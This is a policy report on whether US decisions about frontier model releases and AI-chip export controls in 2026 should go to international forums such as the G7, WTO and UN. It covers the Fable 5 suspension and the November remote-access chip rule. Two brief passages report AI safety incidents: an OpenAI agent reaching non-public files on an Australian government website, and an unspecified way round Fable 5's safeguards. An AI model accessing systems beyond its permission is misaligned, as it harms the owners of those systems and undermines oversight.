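# Should national decisions on frontier AI models and computing power be taken to international forums?

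## What is decided nationally, and what taking it to a forum means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all of them are built by companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. Training and running them takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The governments of those countries can permit, restrict or stop a model's release, and they can control where the chips go. People in other countries use the models, and some are harmed when someone misuses one, so one government's decision can affect countries that had no say in it. It is disputed whether governments should discuss these decisions in international bodies and, if so, in which ones and how early.

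In this report, the deciding state is the one whose government makes or permits the decision, and an affected state is any other state that the decision harms or benefits. A multilateral forum is a standing body or regular meeting of three or more states, which excludes a channel between Washington and Beijing alone. It may be open to all states, like the United Nations General Assembly, or limited in membership, like the G7. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientist Michal Natorski (2025), starts from John Ruggie's classic definition, in which three or more states coordinate under general principles "which specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions". By this definition, five ministers who complain about one American model act multilaterally only if they accept a rule that covers every comparable release, including those from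 their own countries.

### Release decisions and compute decisions

A release decision determines who gets access to a model. Most often the government permits release, which in the United States mostly means not intervening. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give federal agencies access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark and after consulting other American officials. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence, and it names no foreign government or international body.

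A government can instead limit access to selected firms or nationalities, or it can have a model withdrawn. This happened on 12 June 2026, when a US directive barring foreign nationals led the developer Anthropic to disable two models for every customer, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The last form of release decision is to allow open weights. A model's weights are its numerical parameters. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, copy and alter them, and in practice nobody can recall them. Companies usually make this choice, but it still counts as a state's release decision wherever the state directs or permits it.

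Compute decisions concern the means of building and running models. The main instrument is the export control, a national rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology reach foreigners. It can apply to chip shipments, to remote access (a customer abroad rents computing power without owning a chip) or to the data centres that rent it out. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, extended its rules from shipments to remote access through data centres in third countries. It announced the change in a notice about "super intelligence" chips (BIS, 2026). The administration has used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence since September 2026, and the term does not imply a system beyond human ability.

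Few states can make compute decisions that matter. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to a United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI. But Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that running a trained model takes far less computing power than building one, so firms and states around the world can use even the most advanced systems once they have access. Chip controls therefore mostly affect who can build the next model, and have much less effect on models whose weights are already in circulation.

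The legal instrument a government uses doesn't reliably show which kind of decision it has made. The June directive on Anthropic's models was an export control. A US rule of January 2025 put model weights on the export control list alongside chips, and the November 2026 rule removed them, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Exported risk and denied access

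A spillover is an effect of a state's decision on other countries that the state has no built-in reason to consider. Frontier AI produces two spillovers that people often treat as one, although they call for opposite remedies.

Exported risk arises when someone abroad misuses a model that the deciding state has allowed out, or when someone uses it against people abroad. Trager and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Many models are available online, either as a service or as a download, so their effects are worldwide from the first day. Thieves might copy a proprietary model. A biological or chemical agent designed with AI in one country could be released in another, and propaganda or fraudulent e-mail can target people anywhere. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further, treating cross-border harm as inherent in AI supply chains and likely to become more frequent and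 severe. It attributes this to worldwide deployment, data infrastructure that crosses borders, and large differences in states' capacity for oversight. These are reasons to expect such harm, but they don't show how much to expect.

Denied access is the loss to foreigners when the deciding state withholds a model or chips they need. A software firm in Nairobi whose product runs on an American model loses that product when its access to the model is cut off. The trade-policy database Global Trade Alert, in *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the June suspension as an export-related non-tariff measure in force from 12 to 30 June, alongside other trade barriers. Diplomats will think first of a security body for exported risk but of the WTO for denied access.

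Restricting a model reduces the risk exported to other countries but also reduces their access to it, and permitting it does the opposite. So a state that hears only a general complaint about "the effects of American AI decisions" cannot tell whether it is being asked to restrict or permit. One decision can also both deny a country access and put it at risk. Suppose a government allows only its own banks and utilities to use a model that finds software flaws. Foreign banks cannot use the model to find flaws in their own software, and if someone steals it, the thief can use it to find those flaws and attack them.

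The two also differ in whether they can be reversed. A government can lift a suspension, as the US government did after 18 days, though customers may have moved elsewhere by then. It cannot recall model weights once they have been published. Discussion after the event is therefore worth something when access has been denied, but very little when weights have been published.

### How a sensible national decision can be a bad one for the world

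In an invented example, the deciding state gains 10 from releasing a model, and five other states each lose 3 through its misuse. A safeguard, perhaps a month's delay in which software makers abroad repair the flaws that the model can find, would reduce the deciding state's gain from 10 to 8 and each other state's loss from 3 to 1.

| Choice | Deciding state | Five other states together | World |
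|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without the safeguard | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Release with the safeguard | +8 | −5 | +3 |

A government that counts only its own people's interests picks the middle row, which leaves the world 5 worse off than if nobody had released anything. The bottom row is best for the world, but the deciding state will not choose it unprompted, because it would get 8 instead of 10.

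The states can still strike a bargain. The safeguard spares the other five states a loss of 2 each, or 10 in all, while the deciding state loses only 2 by adopting it. If the five offer the deciding state something worth more than 2 to it, and each gives up less than 2 to do so, all six do better than under the bare release. They could offer money, a promise to give the same warning about their own models, or help against chip smuggling.

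An even split comes to 0.4 each, but getting all five states to pay is hard because each does best if the other four pay and it does not. Two of them could cover the whole cost at 1 each and still gain, so a small group may be enough. If the safeguard cost 5 instead of 2, at least three states would have to join, since two would save only 4 between them. The number of affected states that need to take part therefore depends on the safeguard's cost relative to what each would save.

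The example also assumes that the deciding state has the right to release the model, which is why the five pay it to be careful. If they could lawfully block the release, the deciding state would have to pay them instead. A payment of 5 would compensate them for the remaining harm and leave the deciding state with 3. The model is released with the safeguard in both cases, but who pays depends on the law.

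Denied access has the same structure. Suppose that under a ban on all foreign users, the deciding state gains 4 in security and each of the five others loses 2, a net loss of 6 for the world. If the ban covers only named users, the deciding state gains 3 and the others lose 0.5 each, a net gain of 0.5. Choosing the narrower ban leaves the deciding state 1 worse off and the others 7.5 better off in total.

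No government has such a table. States may disagree even about whether an entry is a gain or a loss. For example, a model that finds software flaws could help defenders abroad more than attackers, in which case the delay caused by the safeguard would hurt everyone. Affected states also have a motive to exaggerate their losses once they might be compensated.

### What discussion could add

The first possible gain is information that the deciding state lacked. Other governments know which of their hospitals run old software and which of their firms would stop work without a given model. But a purely self-interested government will change its decision only if it learns something about its own position, not just about losses abroad. Suppose attacks on foreign banks would also cause losses of 3 at the deciding state's own banks, and the safeguard would prevent those losses. The government would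 then get 7 without the safeguard and 8 with it, so once it knows this, it adopts the safeguard without being paid to.

Second, a forum changes how states bargain. When a state negotiates with five governments separately, each can wait for the others to make an offer. In a common meeting, they can all see who has offered nothing. A forum that deals with several subjects also lets states trade a concession on AI for one on another subject.

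The third is pressure to give reasons. A minister who has to defend a refusal before other governments is worse off if the defence is weak, and in the example a loss of more than 2 makes the safeguard the better choice. Governments could give fuller reasons than they do. According to Anthropic, which is an interested party, the letter that ordered the June suspension gave no specific details of the security concern. But pressure works only on a government that cares what the others think, and a government can avoid much of it by claiming secrecy.

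These gains are narrower than the usual ambitions for global AI governance. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper groups the proposals into four functions: sharing scientific knowledge, promoting common norms and standards, spreading access to AI's benefits, and collective security. Spreading access addresses the problem of denied access, and collective security addresses the problem of exported risk. But states could pursue all four without examining any particular national decision.

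### Degrees of involvement

"Taking a decision to a forum" can mean anything from informing other states as a courtesy to giving them a veto. The mildest step is notification, in which the deciding state tells others about a decision before or after it takes effect. Early notice lets them prepare, for instance by repairing software. But notification is one-way, so the deciding state cannot learn anything from it or use it to start a bargain.

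The states need consultation for that, which means the deciding state hears and answers other states' views while the decision can still change. A meeting held the week after a developer publishes its model's weights may be useful, but it is too late to count as consultation on the release.

In a technical review, international experts assess the risks of a decision but cannot overrule it. Review helps most when governments disagree about the entries in the table, and least when they agree on the facts but want different things. In a recommendation, the member states collectively say what the deciding state ought to do. That state can still refuse, though doing so may damage its standing. Only a binding decision places it under a legal duty to comply.

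One body need not hold all these powers. Trager and colleagues give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, which refers violations to the UN Security Council. The Council then decides whether to act. Existing cooperation on AI is low on the scale. Natorski, whose evidence runs to mid-2025, finds that states keep control of the agenda, negotiation and implementation, and that they produce soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

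States can also take the standard they use for decisions to a forum and still make each decision themselves. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not firms or individual projects. National regulators would still deal with the companies. Member states could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and deny those jurisdictions advanced chips. This is closer to Ruggie's rule for a class of actions than a debate about one model is, and releases would not have to wait for a meeting. But states would have to agree on minimum standards in advance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, leaves to future work the question of which decisions an international AI body should make, and by what procedure.

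### Which AI policies are worth internationalising

The most systematic attempt to sort AI policies by their need for international cooperation is *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), by an Oxford-led group. The paper starts from the premise that such cooperation is complex and costly and that not every AI issue needs it. It sorts policies using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate.

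Cross-border externalities are the spillovers described above. Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. United Nations University warns that without coordination this can set off a race to the bottom, in which states compete by lowering their standards. Uneven governance capacity means that some states lack the staff or expertise to oversee AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a partner institute, writes in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, that this creates vulnerabilities for the whole system. Interoperability is the need for rules and technical systems in different countries to work together.

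Dennis and colleagues apply the factors to nine policy areas and find strong benefits from internationalisation in five:

- oversight of compute providers, the firms that rent out computing power
- content provenance, or ways of tracing whether and how AI produced a text or image
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

In the other four (data privacy, the provenance of training data, chip distribution and bias mitigation), they find the benefits lower or mixed. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that governance of these four should stay national or be less internationalised, which goes further than the finding.

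The nine are fields of policy, and they do not include the decision to release a particular model. The fields closest to that decision, evaluations and risk management, are both on the strong side. This supports common methods for testing models, but it does not imply that states should judge the results jointly.

Some compute decisions have a stronger case for international treatment than others. The November 2026 rule, which National Law Review describes in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips bound for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which is chip distribution. It also holds foreign data centres responsible for who their customers are, which is oversight of compute providers. On the Oxford ranking, the second part of the rule has the stronger case. But the ranking's four factors are reasons for states to cooperate, and a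 state that controls the chips may have few such reasons, however much others lose by its choices. Chip distribution can therefore get a mixed result even if being denied access does serious harm.

### The forums

The bodies that could take up these decisions differ widely in who belongs to them and what they can require.

| Forum | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 states: five permanent members with a veto, ten elected for two years | Can bind all UN members; can impose sanctions and authorise force |
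| UN General Assembly processes | All 193 UN members; the Assembly's scientific panel on AI has 40 experts | Resolutions recommend; the panel assesses evidence; the Global Dialogue on AI Governance discusses |
| G7 | Seven advanced economies; the EU also takes part | Joint statements and voluntary codes, by consensus |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Joint statements, by consensus |
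| Financial Stability Board | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the G20 economies and a few others, plus international financial bodies | Assesses risks, recommends standards and reviews members' compliance; cannot bind them |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | About 190 states, with votes weighted largely by economic size | Regular consultations on economic policy, which members must accept; advice that does not bind; loans with conditions |
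| World Trade Organization (WTO) | More than 160 states and customs territories | Binding trade rules, duties to notify measures, and dispute panels; its appeal body has not worked since 2019 |

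## Recent decisions on models and chips, and where other governments discussed them

Three American decisions in 2026 gave other governments reason to react. In April, Anthropic released a model only to selected organisations. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two other models, and in November it changed the rules on advanced chips.

### A limited release: Claude Mythos Preview

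In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was so good at finding software security flaws that wider distribution would be too risky (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Access was by invitation only, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, and about 200 firms had it by early June. The five that Wingrove and Metz name (Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft) are all American.

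The White House reportedly played a part in the release, and the extent of its role matters to other governments. If Washington merely let the company go ahead, a foreign bank that wanted the model needed only Anthropic's consent. If Washington could object to new recipients, the bank needed approval from both, and its own government had a reason to raise the matter with the United States.

The limits denied foreigners access and left them exposed if someone stole the model, as in the earlier example of a model reserved for a country's own banks. But foreigners also benefited from other people's access, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in one of its products, customers everywhere can install the repair. A Frankfurt bank was mainly exposed through software it had written itself, which no American vendor was going to fix.

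Finance officials took the matter up first. They discussed it in April at the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, which bring ministers and central bankers from nearly every country to Washington. It also came before the Financial Stability Board. The Eurogroup, an informal meeting of the euro area's finance ministers, discussed it on 4 May, and the G7 finance ministers issued a communiqué on 19 May. These bodies were a practical choice because banks in different countries depend on the same software and on each other's payments, so an attack on one can affect many. Their meetings were also already scheduled, so governments did not have to agree on a new forum.

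The United States belongs to the IMF, the Financial Stability Board and the G7, so affected states could speak to it directly in those bodies. Because it does not belong to the Eurogroup, ministers there could only agree on a common position to raise elsewhere. None of these four bodies could require Anthropic or the US government to admit anyone to the programme.

All of these meetings came too late for consultation on the release, but they could still influence who got the model next, because a company that releases by invitation can add recipients at any time.

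It is hard to credit the forums with much of what followed. Anthropic had its own commercial and defensive reasons to add recipients, so the figure of 200 firms is not evidence that ministers' requests had any effect. The executive order of 2 June, issued two weeks after the G7 communiqué, still gave foreign governments no role. Access widened most in early June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public. But Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so foreign banks still lacked the ability that had made Mythos important to them.

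### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that used national-security export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected institutions. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic argued that the order was so broad that it had to switch both models off for everybody.

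It was 11:21 pm in Paris and already Saturday morning in Tokyo. Foreign customers had no time to prepare. The company may have had some warning. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Neither Kahn nor Bove mentions any notice to another government.

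The letter was vague, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that people could get similar results from other public models, which the government had not acted against. The company said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

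The two sides disagreed about how much a particular weakness added to what attackers could already do. A technical review by foreign experts could have helped only if someone had shown them the weakness, and a government that left the details out of its letter to the developer was unlikely to share them abroad.

The order disrupted foreign users less than the word "shutdown" suggests, because Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other less powerful models stayed available, as did rival products. Firms that could do their work with those lost some quality and time, while firms that had built products around Fable 5's particular abilities lost more and also learned that Washington could cut off an American supplier overnight.

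G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the order was issued. They discussed access to frontier models for "trusted partners" and issued a statement. Because the G7 works by consensus, the other six could not use the statement to condemn the order over American objections, but they could press the president in person while the decision was still open to change. Of the three cases, this came closest to consultation, although the order was already in force.

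### What ended the June order

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June the government removed the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

The United States was probably not conceding to its G7 allies when Lutnick sent his letter nine days after the Evian summit. The letter referred to "trusted partners", as leaders had at Evian, but the executive order of 2 June had already used the phrase, ten days before the ban and almost two weeks before the leaders met. In the letter, the phrase did not mean allied countries either. Bove reports that the model went to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States, whereas a concession to the G7 would presumably have included at least one recipient from another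 G7 country.

Washington also extended its control over releases after the summit. On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI said it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners that the US government had approved. According to Wingrove and Metz, the administration had requested this restriction. The request suggests that the administration had not accepted its allies' case for access.

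The evidence for the bilateral talks is much stronger. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns, as people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Lutnick's letter gave the company's work with the government on the models' risks as the reason for the partial clearance. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced what it would do in future:

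- give federal authorities its frontier models before release, so that they could test them for weaknesses
- assign research teams to keep its models in line with government priorities
- work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of ways round a model's safeguards, and on a shared plan for responding to them

Each of these addresses an American concern, and none gives another government a role. Anthropic said it hoped the arrangement might become a template for "effective global coordination". If it does, other countries will be using a scale that four American companies drew up with the US government.

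Evian may still have had an effect. The administration objects to global rules on AI, so it would have been reluctant to credit a summit even if one had swayed it. Allied complaints may have made officials more eager to settle quickly. But the talks with Anthropic are enough to explain the timing and terms of the reversal, while the G7 explains neither. The controls also ended for all foreign users at once, with no preference for the allies who had asked for it.

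Anthropic's decision to switch the models off for everyone probably mattered too. It meant that an order aimed at foreigners also cut off American companies and agencies, which gave the government a domestic reason to end the order. If the company had been able to check every user's nationality, Americans would have kept the models, and foreigners might have waited much longer to get them back. In the earlier numerical example, a government might learn of losses at home from a forum, but in June the government did not need a forum to learn of them.

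Some observers doubted that security was the real motive. Anthropic had been in dispute with the Pentagon since it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and Kahn reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought the company had provoked the order by describing its product as too dangerous to release. If the order was part of a domestic dispute, foreign users were affected only incidentally, and arguments from their governments about software risk would not have addressed the reason for it.

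The GPT-5.6 request poses a different difficulty for any forum, because a request that a company obeys may leave no published document, though it affects foreign customers much as an order does. The June order was a legal measure with a date and a scope, and Global Trade Alert could list it as a trade barrier. A duty to notify other states of export controls would not cover such a request.

### The chip rule of November 2026

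Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, complained in June that the administration favoured exporting advanced chips to China while keeping Britons from the best American models. He may have been referring to BIS's decision in January 2026, reported in its *News and Updates*, to consider licences case by case for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The November rule left that policy unchanged and dealt with Chinese companies renting, in third countries, chips they could not freely import.

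BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives the publication date as 19 November. Other governments and their companies therefore had three days to read the rule before they had to comply with it. Press accounts differed on when it took effect, and The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) called the date unconfirmed.

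BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House's security coordination body, had directed and written the rule. This matters to an affected state because its trade officials would normally take a complaint about export licences to the Commerce Department, which issued this rule but did not write it.

The rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The stated reason is that chips sold to buyers in these countries might be diverted to Chinese buyers. Officials decide applications case by case. They consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the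 Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Large numbers of chips may still reach Malaysia, but foreigners are more likely to own them, so counting shipments would not show how the rule limits Malaysian companies' access. A Malaysian start-up could still rent computing power, but the country would have less chance of building its own industry.

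The other part of the rule concerns remote access and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country on a restricted list. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that BIS uses to rate chips. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

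A data centre in Thailand that has 2,000 such chips and rents 700 to the subsidiary of a Chinese company would stay below the threshold. If it rented another 100 to a second Chinese customer, it would exceed the threshold, because the rule adds all such customers together. The operator couldn't avoid this by splitting the chips between two linked sites. Renting them to a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese one wouldn't help either, because the rule also counts indirect access.

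The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago needs American authorisation if it later begins to provide the restricted access, as National Law Review points out. Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to such customers, a term the rule does not define, have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users are exempt.

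The rule makes foreign companies do much of the enforcement. Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers, and exporters must treat a data centre's refusal to share the results as a warning sign. Asianet Newsable reports that the US Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures that include import restrictions. Governments such as Thailand's or Brazil's therefore have to police a US rule on their own territory or risk restrictions on their exports to the United States.

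Some of the states the rule burdens are close partners. Singapore is one of the five even though it has signed the US-led declaration on technology supply chains. Israel is not one of the five, but under another part of the rule its chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that lets factories hand over certain advanced chips without a licence. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any designers that BIS has not already approved by another route.

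The United Arab Emirates did better by negotiating alone. In July 2026 BIS allowed its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, under a May 2025 bilateral framework on AI. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its efforts to prevent diversion, and the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match investments in American data centres. The November rule preserved the arrangement for approved entities. An affected state with money and a military relationship to offer can evidently get better terms without a forum. The five countries on the November list could each try the same, which would suit the United States because they would be competing to offer it more.

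Few responses had been published when the rule was released. The Rio Times carried no statement from Brazil's government. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS now considers this kind of oversight in licence decisions, but because the announcement came before the rule, it does not prove that Malaysia made a concession.

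None of these accounts mentions a multilateral forum that took up the rule. The closest thing to consultation was the American comment procedure. The rule is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the comment period ends. Anyone, including foreign governments, may comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can still amend the text. But a government that comments is one commenter among chip makers and law firms, and it cannot bargain through this procedure.

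### The diffusion rule and the May guidance

The November rule replaced the more ambitious *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The diffusion rule set up three tiers of countries with different access to advanced chips. It controlled the weights only of closed models, meaning those whose developers had not published the weights.

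The rule was to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* noted that the administration promised a replacement "in the future". The formal repeal came 18 months later, as part of the November rule. Until then the regulation remained in law but was not enforced, and foreign buyers had to plan without knowing what the replacement would contain.

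The replacement is milder for most countries, because licences now depend on particular destinations and uses instead of a worldwide scheme. The five named countries are worse off than they were under the unenforced rule. In 2025, a state in the middle tier could have objected alongside many others in the same position. The five are a smaller group with less in common, which makes a joint complaint harder to organise but gives each of them more reason to join one.

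More recently, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, reminded exporters that since November 2023 they have needed a licence to supply companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, even when those companies are located elsewhere. An attentive trade ministry could have seen from this that Washington was turning its attention to Chinese companies' operations in third countries, though not which countries it would name.

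### The WTO complaint and the security exception

A state that wants more than a hearing can bring a case at the WTO. China did so on 12 December 2022, two months after the United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The case, DS615, rests partly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which forbids most export restrictions other than duties and requires each member to treat all other members' trade alike. The November rule is open to the same objections because it requires licences for five members but not for many others.

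A WTO case begins with consultations between the two sides. The United States agreed to hold them but said that national security issues are not suitable for WTO dispute settlement. Two years later, China had still not asked for a panel of three trade experts to rule on the complaint.

The obstacle is the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and war or another "emergency in international relations". A parallel exception for trade in services would matter for access to a model over the internet.

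The United States reads the words "it considers" as covering the whole clause, so that no panel can review a member's claim. WTO panels have rejected this reading. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, the panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and that the member had to invoke the exception in good faith. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs.

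Those rulings help a complainant less than they seem to. There is a stronger case for applying the exception to chips than to steel, because armed forces use advanced computing and the treaty expressly mentions military supply. The United States can also appeal if it loses, and while the WTO's appeal body is out of action, an appeal leaves a ruling without legal force. The United States did this with the steel rulings in January 2023.

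Even a working WTO dispute system would be too slow for some release decisions. A complainant must normally wait 60 days after requesting consultations before it can ask for a panel, or 20 days in urgent cases. The June order lasted 18 days, so a state that filed a complaint on the first day would still have been waiting when the controls ended. WTO remedies do not normally compensate for past losses. The procedure is better suited to the chip rule, which has no end date.

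Through DS615, China obtained a formal meeting about a decision that the United States regards as its own affair. The finance ministers' discussions could not guarantee such a meeting, but WTO members must respond to a request for consultations. The meeting took place after the controls were in force, and it did not require the United States to change anything.

### The three cases compared

| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Chip rule, November 2026 |
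|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic, with a reported White House role | US Commerce Department | BIS, on a text by the Treasury and the National Security Council |
| Who was told, and when | Invited organisations, when they received access | Anthropic, on the evening of the order; no reported notice to other governments | The public, three days before the rule took effect |
| Where governments discussed it | IMF and World Bank meetings, Financial Stability Board, Eurogroup, G7 finance ministers | G7 summit at Evian, three days into the ban | No forum reported; public comments until 19 January 2027 |
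| What changed afterwards | About 200 firms had access by early June | Partial clearance after 14 days, full removal after 18 | No reported change; the rule remains in force |
| Most likely cause of the change | Anthropic's own choices; any effect of the forums is unproven | Talks between Anthropic and Washington | None |

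## The case for leaving these decisions to the state that makes them

No forum took up the November chip rule, as far as published accounts show, and the US government would see nothing wrong with that. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he conceded that AI had some bad elements and called for care. But Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also said the United States opposed anything that could control or restrain the technology, an objection that extends well beyond a global regulator.

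Most of the reasons come from Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He told the Security Council on 23 September that a "prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he had also rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Council a year earlier.

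*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's stance even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Washington is less isolated on who should decide. Russia's delegate told the same Security Council meeting that each state should set its own controls on AI, and that dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), an article for China's Xinhua news agency. Consensus gives every state a veto, so Russia could join such talks without risking a result it disliked.

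### What the G20 ministers agreed

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026. Before G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, says the request covers any body that could write rules. If that includes national regulators, Washington was using an international forum to influence how other states govern AI at home.

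All G20 members, including China and Russia, agreed on a joint statement and the non-binding "Carolina Principles". Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The published text of the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) has no such clause. In it, the ministers aim to apply existing sector rules where appropriate, limit new regulation to gaps in existing law, and consider what is lost when useful products arrive late.

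The principles and the G20 ministerial statement (2026) both state that members should "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The United States has therefore endorsed a text that allows for international discussion. Neither document sets up a procedure for discussing one member's decision about a model or chips.

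Two of the countries on the November chip list, Brazil and Indonesia, belong to the G20 and could cite the statement, in which ministers said they would seek to address "unnecessary market access barriers", including practices that may affect fair competition. Brazil could argue that easier terms for American-owned data centres are such a practice. Washington would presumably answer that security makes the rule necessary, and nobody in the G20 has the power to settle the dispute.

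As of late November, G20 leaders were due to consider the principles near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. They may find it difficult to agree, because G20 foreign ministers ended a meeting in Atlanta on 31 October without a joint text, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. The American position may also not last beyond the year, because Britain has the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to make AI central to it, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

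### Arguments against letting a forum decide

Kratsios's main argument is about accountability. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he told the Council, and he urged other governments to do the same for their own people. He argues that a decision on a frontier model affects the safety and prosperity of the deciding state's public, and that the public should be able to remove whoever makes it. Since they cannot remove foreign ministers or UN officials, he concludes that their own government should decide.

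But people in other affected states have the same interest and no vote. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, The Indian Express reports. Australians cannot vote out the American officials who decide what OpenAI may do. Americans likewise have no say when Beijing lets a Chinese company publish a model's weights. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from threats such as a pandemic caused by a weapon that someone abroad had made with AI's help. If Washington heard Australia's views before deciding, officials whom Americans can remove would still make the decision, so the accountability argument counts against a foreign veto but not against consultation.

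A second argument is that the state with the classified evidence should decide. Some of what a government knows about a model is secret, and sharing it widely would do harm. In June, for example, American officials would have risked spreading the way round Fable 5's safeguards if they had explained it to 193 governments. Without such evidence, an international body would have to guess or take the deciding state's word.

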